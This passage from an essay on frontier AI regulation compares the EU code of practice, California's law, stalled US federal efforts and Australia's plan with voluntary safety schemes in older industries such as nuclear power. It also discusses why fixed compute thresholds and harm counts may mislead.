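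A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that it obeys the same law. A developer that leaves the code therefore still has the same obligations, unlike one that leaves the American pledges.

California's law makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives the frameworks some legal force, but each company still writes its own and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The penalty is also small, since a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Illinois will add an outside check through yearly audits, but only from 2028.

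The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. On 7 October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework that would require independent auditors to confirm that a model met federal safeguards before its release. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that senators had left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws by early December.

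Australia's November plan would give its new regulator six duties to enforce, backed by "significant penalties". But Piper Alderman points out that the government has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of the companies covered. The government has agreed to explore limits on using a company's incident reports against it, but its announcement of the new duties didn't mention any. Airlines' reporting programmes depend on similar protection for pilots.

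### Why the older cases may mislead

AI changes much faster than cars or reactors. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles and close supervision, then write more specific rules as safety practices mature, because detailed rules could soon be out of date. But broad principles are harder to check, and the most convincing checks in the older cases relied on fixed measurements.

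The EU's threshold shows how quickly a fixed measure can become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold does not count improvements made after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a developer can also make a model more capable at that stage, for example by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools and a memory.

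Voluntary action could also be more useful in AI safety because the field is new. Morgenstern and Pizer expect larger and cheaper gains in fields that nobody has studied closely than in energy efficiency, where firms already had a reason to save. AI safety may still offer many cheap improvements, in which case 5% would be too low an estimate of the gains.

There are few frontier AI developers, so they can watch each other closely, as the nuclear utilities did. But most of those utilities were not competing with each other when they founded INPO, whereas an AI developer that slows down may lose customers and staff to its rivals.

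Researchers judged many of the older schemes by counting harm. They cannot judge a voluntary standard for the most serious AI risks this way, because the accident record would probably look the same whether or not the standard worked.

The comparison with other industries is weakest if a single AI failure could be irreversible. Bhopal, Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon each led an industry to create or strengthen its safety schemes, and those industries had time to learn from their mistakes. Experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause a disaster that left no time to learn from it. For illustration, if the chance of such a disaster were 10%, a scheme that reduced it by 5%, about as much as the typical energy programme reduced emissions, would leave it at 9.5%.
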